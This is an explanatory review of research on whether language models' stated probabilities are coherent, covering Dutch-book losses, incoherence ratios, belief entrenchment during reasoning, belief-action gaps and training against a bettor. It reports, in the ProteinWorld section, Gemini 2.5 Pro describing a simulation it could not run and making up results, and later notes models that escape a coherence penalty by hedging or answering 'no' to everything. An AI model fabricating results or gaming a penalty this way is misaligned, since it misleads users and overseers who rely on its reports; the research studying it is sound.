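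Reason and colleagues measure the loss as a share of the system's starting wealth. At every moment, the system must have enough money to pay the most it could owe on everything it has sold. The largest share that a bettor can be sure of taking is then

$$\frac{D}{1+D}.$$

Suppose a system prices a ticket at 0.6 now but expects a price of 0.5 on average after the update. $D$ is 0.1, so the bettor can take 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. If the system starts with 1, the trades are as follows.

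1. The bettor sells the system 0.909 of a ticket at 0.6 per ticket, for 0.545.
2. The bettor buys a contract from the system that will pay 0.909 times the ticket's price after the update. The system expects that price to average 0.5, so it charges 0.455. It now has 0.909.
3. After the update, the system pays out on this contract. The bettor buys back the 0.909 of a ticket at the new price, which returns exactly the same amount to the system.
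4. The payouts on the two ticket trades cancel, and the system is left with 0.909.

The trades can't be any larger, because the price after the update could be 1. The system would then owe 0.909 on the contract, which is all it has.

No other set of trades does better. Let $f$ be the amount the system will receive or pay on the tickets it trades before the update, and let $L$ be its sure loss.

1. Every trade is fair at the system's prices when it happens. The system's final wealth therefore averages $1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}[f] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{later}}[f]$, where the two averages use the current and the expected future prediction.
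2. Since the system always ends with at most $1 - L$, the loss $L$ is at most $\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{later}}[f]$. This difference is at most $D$ times the gap between the highest and lowest values of $f$.
3. The rule about covering every possible payment limits that gap to $1 - L$. So $L \le D(1-L)$, which rearranges to $L \le D/(1+D)$. ∎

Even when $D$ is 1, a bettor can take at most half the system's wealth in a single update. But if a discrepancy of 0.1 recurred at every update, the system would have only 39% of its money left after ten. The formula doesn't show whether 0.6 or 0.5 is closer to the truth, and Reason and colleagues stress that neither prediction has to be inaccurate.

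### How much of an update is predictable

The sure loss is difficult to estimate from a limited number of trial updates. It also takes no account of how much the predictions normally move. Reason and colleagues therefore introduce the incoherence ratio, which divides the squared predictable part of the change by the variance of the updated prediction. For a yes-or-no statement it comes to

$$\Psi = \frac{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{later}}] - p_{\text{now}}\bigr)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(p_{\text{later}})}.$$

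Here are four systems with a current price of 0.6, each with two equally likely prices after the update.

| Possible later prices | Average later price | Largest sure loss | Incoherence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.1% | infinite |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 9.1% | 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.06 |
| 0.2 and 1.0 | 0.6 | none | 0 |

The top three systems are equally exploitable, but one of them moves to 0.5 whatever the news is, so it has learned nothing from the news. To estimate the ratio, a tester draws possible new data from the model's own predictions, updates the model on them, records the new prediction, and repeats this many times, without needing any outcomes. Real-world data would mix inconsistency with inaccuracy, since a model's predictions can be inaccurate without being inconsistent. One weakness of the ratio is that random noise in the updating procedure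 increases the variance and makes the model look more coherent.

A low estimate doesn't settle whether a model is exactly coherent, so Reason and colleagues add a statistical test, also based on betting. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 and stakes up to half of their current wealth on each trial update, betting that the prediction will move in the direction it has moved on average so far. If the model is coherent, earlier updates don't help to predict the next one, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the bettor has 20 and reject coherence at the 5% level. If the bettor never reaches 20, the model may still be incoherent by an amount too small for the test to detect.

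### Choosing which data to collect

Reason and colleagues applied these tools to statistical models rather than language models. On eight datasets, models that update exactly by Bayes' rule had ratios indistinguishable from zero. One of the two versions of TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, made the most accurate predictions on seven of the eight datasets. But on every classification dataset, TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of an approximate Bayesian method that was generally less accurate.

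Incoherence can affect decisions about which data to collect. When data are expensive, a model can help choose the next observation by estimating how much each option would reduce its uncertainty. One standard formula takes the uncertainty in the current prediction and subtracts the uncertainty expected after the update. Another starts instead from the uncertainty in the expected future prediction. These starting points are identical for a coherent model, so the formulas lead to the same choices, but they can favor different data when the model is incoherent.

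In one experiment, a simplified Bayesian regression model started with 25 data points and chose 100 more in each of 100 simulated environments. When it used the formula based on its current prediction, it ended up with worse data than random selection would have given. With the other formula, it did almost as well as exact Bayesian updating.

A broader experiment used eight approximate models in 1,000 environments. The two formulas disagreed on between 26% and 80% of decisions, depending on the model, and the one based on the current prediction did worse on average for all eight. Models with higher incoherence ratios distorted the value of each observation more, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But the ratio was unrelated to the size of the loss from a disagreement, which depended mainly on the model's accuracy. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, yet the loss from a disagreement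 was nearly nine times as large for one as for the other. Reason and colleagues regard incoherence as a warning sign that is not conclusive by itself.

### Language models that supply their own evidence

Researchers have tested the martingale property in language models by letting a model read its own output. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the idea with a drug trial of 100 patients, of whom 50 have been observed. A company asks a model to invent results for the other 50, one after another, and then to predict an outcome. The model has learned nothing new about the drug, so its prediction, averaged over many sets of invented patients, should be the same as before. If it isn't, the model has in effect treated its own inventions as evidence, which Falck and colleagues call introspective hallucination.

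They tested models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data for which they knew the correct answer. They found violations in some settings. In one example, the property held over short runs of generated data, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. They concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. The models are now old, and most people use chatbots for very different tasks.

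Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to multiple-choice questions. They told two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to answer the same question repeatedly in one long reply, and read the probability of each option directly from the model before every answer. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it, since individual runs could still move in predictable ways.

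Two methods reduced the early drift. One was to put in the prompt a few "seed" answers that the model had given earlier when asked the question in the ordinary way. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones. The fine-tuning objective didn't use the correct answers. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B. Calibration error is the typical gap between the model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right.

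| Method | Accuracy, common-sense questions | Calibration error, common-sense questions | Calibration error, academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 78% | 0.107 | 0.246 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 | 0.176 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 78% | 0.114 | 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 | 0.157 |

Without seeds, the long run of answers was much less accurate than a single ordinary answer, so the probabilities had settled on worse values. Adding five seeds reduced the drift and restored accuracy, but worsened calibration on the common-sense questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reducing drift does not steadily improve calibration.

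### Reasoning that reinforces the first guess

Models that reason before answering also change their minds along the way. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the direction of the change is predictable from the model's initial view. For many questions, they fitted the line

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{before}} + \text{error},$$

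where $b$ is the probability that the model's text expresses. The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score. It should be 0 if the initial view doesn't predict the change. If it is 0.1, a model that starts out 0.5 more confident on one question than on another will also raise its confidence by 0.05 more, on average. He and colleagues call a positive score belief entrenchment.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of material: forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine-learning conference. Combining these with three system prompts gave 54 set-ups for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the score was positive in 51 of them. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking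 barely lowered the overall average, from 0.075 to 0.072.

When two copies of a model instead debated opposite sides of a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, but none of the 18 differed significantly from zero. This suggests that entrenchment depends on how the reasoning is set up, at least for forecasts.

GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimated the probability each step expressed. Its ratings correlated with those of two human readers at 0.88 and 0.72, though on only about 20 problems each. Random errors in its ratings can't explain the positive scores, because they push the slope down. If GPT-4o rates the first step too high, the measured change that follows will be too low.

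A more serious doubt is that a positive score may not always indicate bad reasoning. If a model's first guesses lean the right way but not far enough, thinking would move them further in the same direction, so its score would be positive even though its forecasts improved. The forecasting results count against this explanation, because set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than always answering 0.5. He and colleagues didn't find the same link for paper decisions, which they attribute to noise in the decisions. The link can't be checked for opinions, which have no correct answers.

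A bettor could use these results to profit on average over many questions by buying tickets when a model starts out confident and selling them back after it has reasoned. This would not be a Dutch book, because the model's confidence could still fall on any one question.

### Agents that update on experiments

*From Prompts to Posteriors* looks only for static Dutch books, in prices for negated, nested and reworded questions. When the models answered in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios contained a contradiction for almost every combination of model and question type. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. The study tests belief updating without bets, by comparing the models' probabilities with a Bayesian calculation.

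It does this in two games. In Twenty Questions, a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The Bayesian calculation uses the model's own probabilities for the answers given each animal, so it tests whether the model's conclusions fit its own assumptions, which is close to what Lewis's bets would test. In ProteinWorld, the model has to identify one of eight invented proteins from up to six laboratory measurements. The prompt gives all the relevant probabilities, so a mistake there may just be an arithmetic error.

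Without reasoning, all five models that the study tested this way departed substantially from the Bayesian answer after a few experiments. In one small example with four proteins, Gemma-4-31B gave the most likely protein a probability of 0.643, when the correct figure was 0.967. With reasoning, it gave the correct figure, and it also stayed mostly consistent with its own assumptions for up to ten rounds of Twenty Questions.

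A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the answer, so it calls for a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, and it wrote a correct simulation when it could run code. When it couldn't, it described a simulation anyway and made up the results. The table shows its probabilities after two measurements in one example.

| Protein | Correct probability | Gemini, reasoning only | Gemini, reasoning and code |
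|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.266 |

Each of Gemini's columns adds up to 1, so a bettor who saw only these final prices could not make a Dutch book against either. To profit from the wrong prices, the bettor would need to know the prices Gemini gave before the measurements, or which protein it was.

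## Whether the prices are the model's beliefs

A bettor trades against the numbers a model writes. When a person says "60%", they are usually expressing a degree of belief, and the philosophical Dutch book argument assumes this link. A language model writes "60%" the way it writes any other text, because its network gave that continuation a high probability. A Dutch book against such numbers therefore does not necessarily show that the model has incoherent beliefs.

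### Goldstein's argument that next-word predictors must be exploitable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Goldstein argues from three premises that next-word predictors are bound to give incoherent probabilities when people question them in separate chats, however much data and computing power are used to train them.

1. The model's token probabilities, meaning its probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, depend on what the question means. For example, it gives "yes" the same probability after "Is A true?" as it gives "no" after "Is A not true?". Goldstein calls this semantic coherence.
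2. The model is unsure which probability to state. It spreads its token probabilities over several answers, as if it were weighing several hypotheses, none of which gets as much as half of the total weight.
3. The model outputs either the answer with the highest token probability, which is called greedy selection, or an answer drawn at random according to the token probabilities.

In Goldstein's example, A and B can't both be true, and the model weighs three hypotheses about how likely they are.

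| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Every hypothesis is coherent. Under greedy selection, the model outputs 30% for A and 40% for B, because the first hypothesis has the most weight. But the other two hypotheses both assign 30% to "A or B", and together they outweigh the first, so the model outputs 30% for "A or B". A bettor sells the model the two separate tickets for a total of 0.70 and buys the combined one for 0.30. The payouts cancel, so the bettor makes a sure profit of 0.40, or 0.13 per unit of total stake.

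A person with the same doubts would average the hypotheses. That gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", so the first two add up to the third.

Choices can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C and 0.2 to each of B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. In separate chats, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. If it pays a little for each swap, a bettor can trade it from B to A, then to C, then back to B, leaving it with the same option and less money.

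Goldstein accepts that the problem can disappear within one conversation, because the model can see its earlier answers and make the next one consistent with them. This agrees with the stock-return tests, where most of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence disappeared when it answered all 14 questions in one reply.

### Does the argument reach models trained by reinforcement learning?

The contradiction in Goldstein's example arises when the model turns a spread of possible answers into a single one. If the model draws its answers at random from that spread, they average 21%, 25% and 46% over many chats, the same as the person's. A tester who asked each question often enough and averaged the replies would find no contradiction to exploit. In the stock-return tests, averaging could remove little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence because its answers hardly varied. Unless those queries used greedy selection,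 most of its contradictions probably had some other source.

The argument also does not set a minimum loss. A model that is bound to be exploitable might lose 0.13 per unit of stake, as in the example, or 0.0021, as GPT-OSS-120B did.

Most chatbots go through further training after learning to predict text. In reinforcement learning, developers train the model to give high-scoring answers more often, such as those that people prefer or a program can verify. Goldstein treats this as irrelevant because the model still produces text from its token probabilities. That defends the third premise well, but the case for the second premise depends on the model predicting text. Texts disagree about how likely something is, so an accurate predictor of them has to spread its probability over several answers.

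Now suppose developers use the Brier score as a penalty in training. If a model states the probability $r$ and the event has probability $m$ given everything the model has to go on, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r - \text{outcome})^2\bigr] = (r-m)^2 + m(1-m).$$

The penalty is smallest when $r$ equals $m$, and drawing $r$ at random increases it. In Goldstein's example, a model that minimized this penalty would always answer 21%, 25% and 46%. It would satisfy the first and third premises and still be coherent. Goldstein considers token probabilities like these but replies that next-word training works against them. That reply doesn't apply to a model that developers have further trained on outcomes.

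So the argument does not show that every language model must be exploitable. It also leaves open how exploitable models become after other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as training on human preferences. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues as evidence that training on outcomes makes forecasts more coherent even when coherence is not the training target. But the improvement was small and did not extend to negated questions.

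### Two authors who disagree

The first premise is also doubtful. Goldstein expects accurate prediction to push a model toward semantic coherence, because people who accept a claim usually accept what follows from it. But a theorem in Dragonevskiy's paper on bounded bettors shows that accurate prediction can also push a model away from it.

Suppose two kinds of author wrote equal shares of a model's training text. Enthusiasts always write that people will live on Mars in 2070, and skeptics always write that nobody will. Enthusiasts write casually 80% of the time and formally 20% of the time, while for skeptics it is the other way around. After a casual question, a perfect predictor works out by Bayes' rule how likely the author is to be an enthusiast:

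$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 when the question is casual and 0.2 when it is formal. A bettor sells it the Mars ticket for 0.80 in casual language, then buys the ticket back for 0.20 in formal language. The payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps 0.60.

In general, if each kind of author uses their typical style with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, the two prices are $(1+\rho)/2$ and $(1-\rho)/2$, and the bettor collects their difference, $\rho$. Dragonevskiy states the profit as $\rho$, which is the profit from buying one ticket and selling one. The profit per unit of total stake is $\rho/2$, or 0.30 in the example.

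Within either style, the prices are coherent. After a casual question, for instance, the predictor gives 0.8 to the claim and 0.2 to its negation. Training usually rewards a model for giving a high probability to the word that came next, without comparing its answers to the same question in two styles. More data or a larger model would not help, since the predictor in the theorem is already perfect.

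Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that the predictor has done nothing wrong, since style is evidence about the author in this text and a good reasoner uses evidence. But Dragonevskiy replies that the situation changes once people use the model as an assistant. Users can choose to write casually or formally, and their choice has no bearing on Mars, so the company that deploys the model can require the same price for all wordings it considers equivalent. Dragonevskiy describes the defect as a mismatch between training for imitation and use as an assistant, not as a mistake in applying Bayes' rule.

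The reply is convincing for questions about Mars or the height of mountains, but weaker where the wording is evidence about the answer. For example, a question about a rare disease phrased in precise clinical language may well come from a doctor with a reason to suspect that disease. Testers have to exclude such cases when they decide which wordings are equivalent.

The example also suggests a deeper problem with calling these prices beliefs. The predictor's 0.8 is an accurate probability that the author will say yes, but it would be a strange credence about Mars, because nothing about Mars changes with the style of the question. The theorem covers only pure predictors, so it does not show how much of this still applies to a chatbot after further training.

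### Experiment E-A0

Dragonevskiy's first experiment, E-A0, measured how much a bettor could take from four small chat models. Three were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the fourth was SmolLM3-3B. The experiment used 600 groups of related statements, some about invented things and some about real capitals, rivers and mountains. The groups tested negation, paraphrase, "and", chains of comparisons (if X is higher than Y and Y is higher than Z, then X is higher than Z) and, on an exploratory basis, "if" statements.

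Each question came in three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian. Half of the prompts contained irrelevant text, which had greatly increased incoherence in Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return tests. Dragonevskiy read each price from the probabilities the model gave to the possible first tokens of its answer, rather than asking the model for a number.

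Before the experiment, Dragonevskiy wrote down a rule that he would close the research program if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for all the models. He kept the dated file himself rather than depositing it with an outside registry. The medians were between 0.000 and 0.024, so the program had failed by this rule. He accepted this result for the median, then looked for contradictions that the median did not show.

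| Result without irrelevant text | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit within one format (the planned measure) | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Median profit on negations, Russian yes/no | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Median profit on negations, English true/false | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Mean profit from trading between these two formats | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |

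The planned measure pooled checks of very different difficulty. A system that prices every statement at 1 passes all the checks on paraphrases, statements joined by "and", and chains of comparisons, and fails only the checks on negations. Because most of the checks are so easy to pass, the median could be close to zero even if a system did badly on negations.

A bettor who could trade between the Russian and English formats made 0.15 per unit of stake against the smallest model, which corresponds to an average gap of 0.30 between the two prices. *From Prompts to Posteriors* calls the relevant property extensionality, meaning that probabilities attach to events and not to their descriptions.

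Dragonevskiy notes that his theorem predicts this kind of failure, but that a pattern found afterward does not test the theorem. A simpler explanation is that the formats differ in both language and style, and a small model may handle one of the languages better. The 7B model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals, but on negations and paraphrases about real comparisons, the median guaranteed profit against it was 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. The maximum is 0.50, reached when a model is certain of both a claim and its negation. Dragonevskiy connects these failures with facts the model has not learned well. Ignorance combined with overconfidence could produce them even if every author in the training text agreed about the rivers.

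#### Errors in reading the prices

Three technical errors had also distorted the prices. The Cyrillic letter labeling one option was identical to the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the answers. Dragonevskiy had to throw away that first run. The template for one model's reasoning mode also used up the first token of the answer. Finally, results from the numbered choices barely correlated with those from the other two formats and flipped when irrelevant text came first, so the table's comparison of formats leaves them out.

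Dragonevskiy had a filter that excluded a question if the expected answers received less than half of the model's probability, but the filter did not catch any of these errors by itself. Trading between formats revealed them by producing implausible profits. This is a reason to use such trades to audit a test, but a profit may also come from the tester's own software rather than from the model's beliefs, if it has any.

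#### Coherent because certain

In a later experiment, Dragonevskiy went back to the near-zero medians and measured how far the prices were from 0.5. His score, informativeness, is 0 for a price of 0.5 and 1 for a price of 0 or 1. The 7B model scored about 1 on almost everything. Even its 10th-percentile scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, depending on the type of check. A score of 0.70 means a price of about 0.95 or 0.05. The smallest Qwen model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

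The larger Qwen models therefore looked more coherent at least partly because they were more certain, like the system in the coin example that was sure of heads. SmolLM3-3B behaved more sensibly and was much more confident about real things than about invented ones. Dragonevskiy concludes that one cannot tell from the bettor's profit alone whether a model's coherence is well founded or comes from blind certainty.

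### Do stated probabilities fit the model's decisions?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (first released in February as *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*), Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' actions reflect the same beliefs as their statements. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate chat, they gave it the same patient's case and had it diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

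They did not need to know how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm. If the stated probability is the belief behind the model's decisions, two things should hold whatever its preferences are.

- **The probability should contain everything the model knows about the outcome.** Suppose a model gives 30% to many patients but diagnoses only some of them, and those patients turn out to be ill more often. Its decisions then reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out.
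- **The decisions should follow the probability.** As the stated probability rises, a diagnosis should become more likely relative to ruling the condition out.

A model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the first test, which is one reason for having the second.

The study covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 patients each. The table shows how much knowing whether the patient really had the condition improves predictions of a model's decision from its stated probability. The model never had that information, so the figure should be about zero for a model that passes the first test.

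| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 22.8% | −2.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

In a separate statistical test, all 16 combinations of model and condition departed from the first requirement, though many of the departures were small. Twelve of the 16 improvements remained significant when the prediction also used the patient's clinical details. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations of the second requirement. Llama 4 Scout's decisions moved in the wrong direction in half of the comparisons between diagnosing diabetes and ruling it out.

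Yamin and colleagues also tested the probabilities separately from the models' decisions. They used a version of the expected evidence check from the news forecasts, with another fact about the patient as the evidence. The models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical baseline, and no model was consistently the best. Models whose probabilities fitted their decisions well did not necessarily do well on this check. Four models are too few for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that a bettor's profit is a poor guide to whether a model acts on its stated probabilities.

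*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found another loose connection, between agents' preferred actions and their reports about the current state of their environment. Of 682 changes in preferred action, only 14 came with at least one of six reports changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An agent can change its plan without changing its beliefs about the facts. But in 66 of the 161 changes from the best action to a worse one, all six reports stayed correct, so a wrong belief about the current state does not explain those mistakes. The reports did help somewhat in predicting when an agent was about to switch to a worse action.

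### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat each answer as an imperfect measurement of a belief that nobody can observe directly. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. They asked for 16 different outputs for every case, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets at stated odds. They then used some of a model's outputs to estimate the model's degree of belief in each case as a single number, and tried to predict the other outputs from that number.

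For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. The models' stated probabilities were relatively good measurements of the hidden belief. Weaker models were much less predictable.

This result weakens Goldstein's further claim that incoherent outputs count seriously against ascribing beliefs to language models. Suppose a model gives a probability of 60% but rejects a bet that would be favorable at that probability. Smolin and Wilder show that both answers can rise and fall with the same hidden number if the model converts that number into a percentage and a betting decision in different ways. A bettor could exploit the mismatch even though both answers came from one belief. Such mismatches were also much rarer in the most capable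 models.

Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then continued from that point in several separate branches, and found that its beliefs had changed meaningfully during the reasoning. It can therefore make sense to ascribe a belief to one particular chat and not to the underlying model. On that view, a Dutch book made across two chats is like one made against two people who disagree. The bettor still profits at the expense of the company that pays for both sets of bets, but neither chat has to be incoherent.

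### What philosophers require of a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that bets can reveal what a language model believes. A person who wants money has a reason to bet according to their real credences, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They propose looking inside the network for a pattern of activity that marks statements as true or false. Their four conditions for calling such a pattern a belief, each a matter of degree, are also useful for judging a model's prices.

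| Condition | What it requires | What it shows if a bettor finds no Dutch book |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly right answers where the model ought to know them | Nothing, since a system that is certain of falsehoods can pass |
| Coherence | Agreement with logic and probability, and the same answer after rewording | The tested answers meet the condition, if the test included rewordings |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading beliefs works across subjects | Little, unless the questions cover many subjects |
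| Use | The model relies on the pattern when it produces its output | Nothing, since the bettor sees only the prices |

Herrmann and Levinstein explain that coherence alone is too weak, because a pattern that tracked what is true in some imaginary world would also be perfectly coherent. In earlier work, they found that a method of searching networks for coherent patterns was fragile. Accuracy has limits too. Patterns found by another method were over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate once the statements included negations. Yamin and colleagues try to test the fourth condition, use, from the outside. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs also have to change coherently over time, which could be tested by a bettor who trades before and after an update.

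In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider it plausible that language models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the three usual methods could measure any such credences correctly.

- **Asking the model for a number.** The model draws its reply at random, so the number could easily have been different.
- **Asking many times and counting the answers.** The counts depend on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature, which controls how strongly the model favors its likeliest words.
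- **Reading the probability of "yes" from the network.** That is a probability of a word and not of a claim. The model could also have agreed with "sure" or "absolutely", and it is unclear how to count "probably". The probability can change too when the question has the same meaning but different wording.

Coherence can't settle which reading is right. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model answers "yes" to a claim with probability 0.7 and to its negation with probability 0.3, and otherwise answers "no". At a temperature of 0.5, these probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16, and at a temperature of 2 they become 0.60 and 0.40. All three pairs add up to 1, so a bettor who can trade only these two tickets can't guarantee a profit against any of them. But at most one pair can be the model's credences. Keeling and Street suggest the temperature used in training, usually 1, as the least arbitrary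 choice, but they know of no mechanism that would make answers at that temperature reliably reflect the model's beliefs.

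## Training a model against a bettor

The bettor's profit depends only on a model's own answers, so developers can use it as a penalty in training, even on questions whose answers nobody knows. Andrews proposes this and suggests having a second model use past penalties to write new questions that are likely to expose contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a linear program scores a whole set of answers exactly. This could give a less noisy training signal than a reward model, a network that learns to predict how good an answer is.

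Training lowers a penalty in whatever way is easiest, and making the model a better forecaster is rarely the easiest way. Andrews therefore describes the penalty's role as "measurement and regularization, not a standalone objective", meaning that developers should add it to other training goals rather than use it alone.

### Answers that are coherent but empty

A model can pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 0.5 to everything. It can pass every check by being certain of an imaginary world, like the system in the coin example that was sure of heads.

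A model can also appear coherent because it doesn't commit to either answer. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave small open models 204 logic problems, each with some premises and a conclusion. In one query they asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and in another whether its negation did. Consistent premises can't imply both, so the two probabilities of "yes" should add up to at most 1. The violation score is the amount by which the sum exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. Mohammad and Hasan counted a model as committed if it gave one side a probability of at least 0.6 and at least 0.1 more than the other.

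| Model | Problems on which it committed | Average sum of the two probabilities | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.4% | 0.115 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.9% | 0.674 | 0.166 |
| Phi-2 | 41.7% | 1.164 | 0.195 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 79.4% | 1.698 | 0.698 |

Qwen2.5-3B has by far the lowest violation score, but it achieved this by answering "no" to nearly every question. It committed to an answer on only 15 problems and was right on 12 of them. Answering "no" twice is correct when the premises leave the conclusion open, but they did so in only a minority of the problems.

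This escape works because the violation score doesn't count sums below 1. If the queries had asked whether the conclusion was *true*, a bettor could have bought both tickets from Qwen2.5-3B for an average of 0.115 and collected 1, for a guaranteed profit of 0.44 per unit of stake. De Finetti's full test therefore rules out low answers to both queries, but it still allows 0.5 for each.

Mohammad and Hasan describe a trade-off between coherence and commitment. Part of it is arithmetic, because they calculate the violation from the same sum they use to measure commitment. Their more important point seems to be the warning that models may learn to hedge if developers penalize contradictions but not silence during training. In both of the model families where they compared two sizes, the larger model contradicted itself less and committed less.

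### A penalty with too many solutions

Dragonevskiy tested what happens when the bettor's profit becomes part of the training objective. His first training experiment, E-A1, used the smallest model from E-A0, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The objective in this series of experiments has the form

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{profit} + \mu\,(p - t)^2.$$

The task loss penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the correct answer to a factual question. The profit comes from two kinds of book. If the model prices a statement at $p$ and its negation at $\bar p$, the bettor makes a guaranteed $|p + \bar p - 1|/2$ per unit of stake. If it prices the same statement at $p$ in the Russian yes-or-no format and at $p'$ in the English true-or-false format, the bettor makes a guaranteed $|p - p'|/2$. The last term is a Brier penalty on statements whose truth value $t$ is known. E-A1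 set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\mu$ to 0, which removed the Brier penalty.

Suppose the model prices a true statement at 0.9 and its negation at 0.6, which gives the bettor a profit of 0.25. Training can remove this profit by moving the prices to 0.9 and 0.1, to 0.5 and 0.5, or even to 0.4 and 0.6. Lowering either price reduces the profit equally fast, so the bettor's term does not push the model toward the true answer.

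Dragonevskiy trained the model four times with different random seeds, and four more times on the same data without the bettor. The table shows average results on statements not used in training, both for these runs and for the follow-up experiment, E-A1b, which added the Brier penalty. The "chain" rows cover chains of comparisons like those in E-A0. The bettor did not trade on these chains during training.

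| | Untrained | E-A1, facts only | E-A1, with bettor | E-A1b, facts only | E-A1b, with bettor and Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit between formats | 0.10 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Mean profit on chains | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55% | 86% | 79% | 83% | 85% |
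| Accuracy on chain questions | 72–73% | 95% | 70% | 94% | 91% |

In E-A1, the profit on negations fell more than a hundredfold compared with training on facts alone, which met Dragonevskiy's criterion of a threefold reduction. The other two criteria were not met. Profit between formats fell by a factor of 2.2, slightly more than the required 2, but the results of the individual runs overlapped too much for the reduction to count. The model was also supposed to stay as accurate on facts as it was without the bettor, but its accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower.

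These averages combine very different runs. One run turned out as Dragonevskiy had hoped, with a profit of 0.006 on negations, 85.5% accuracy on facts and 97.5% on chain questions. Two of the four runs did no better than chance on chain questions. He found two kinds of failure. In one, the prices had all moved to 0.5. In the other, they had become extreme and were consistent with each other but no longer related to the truth. The bettor could make almost nothing from either.

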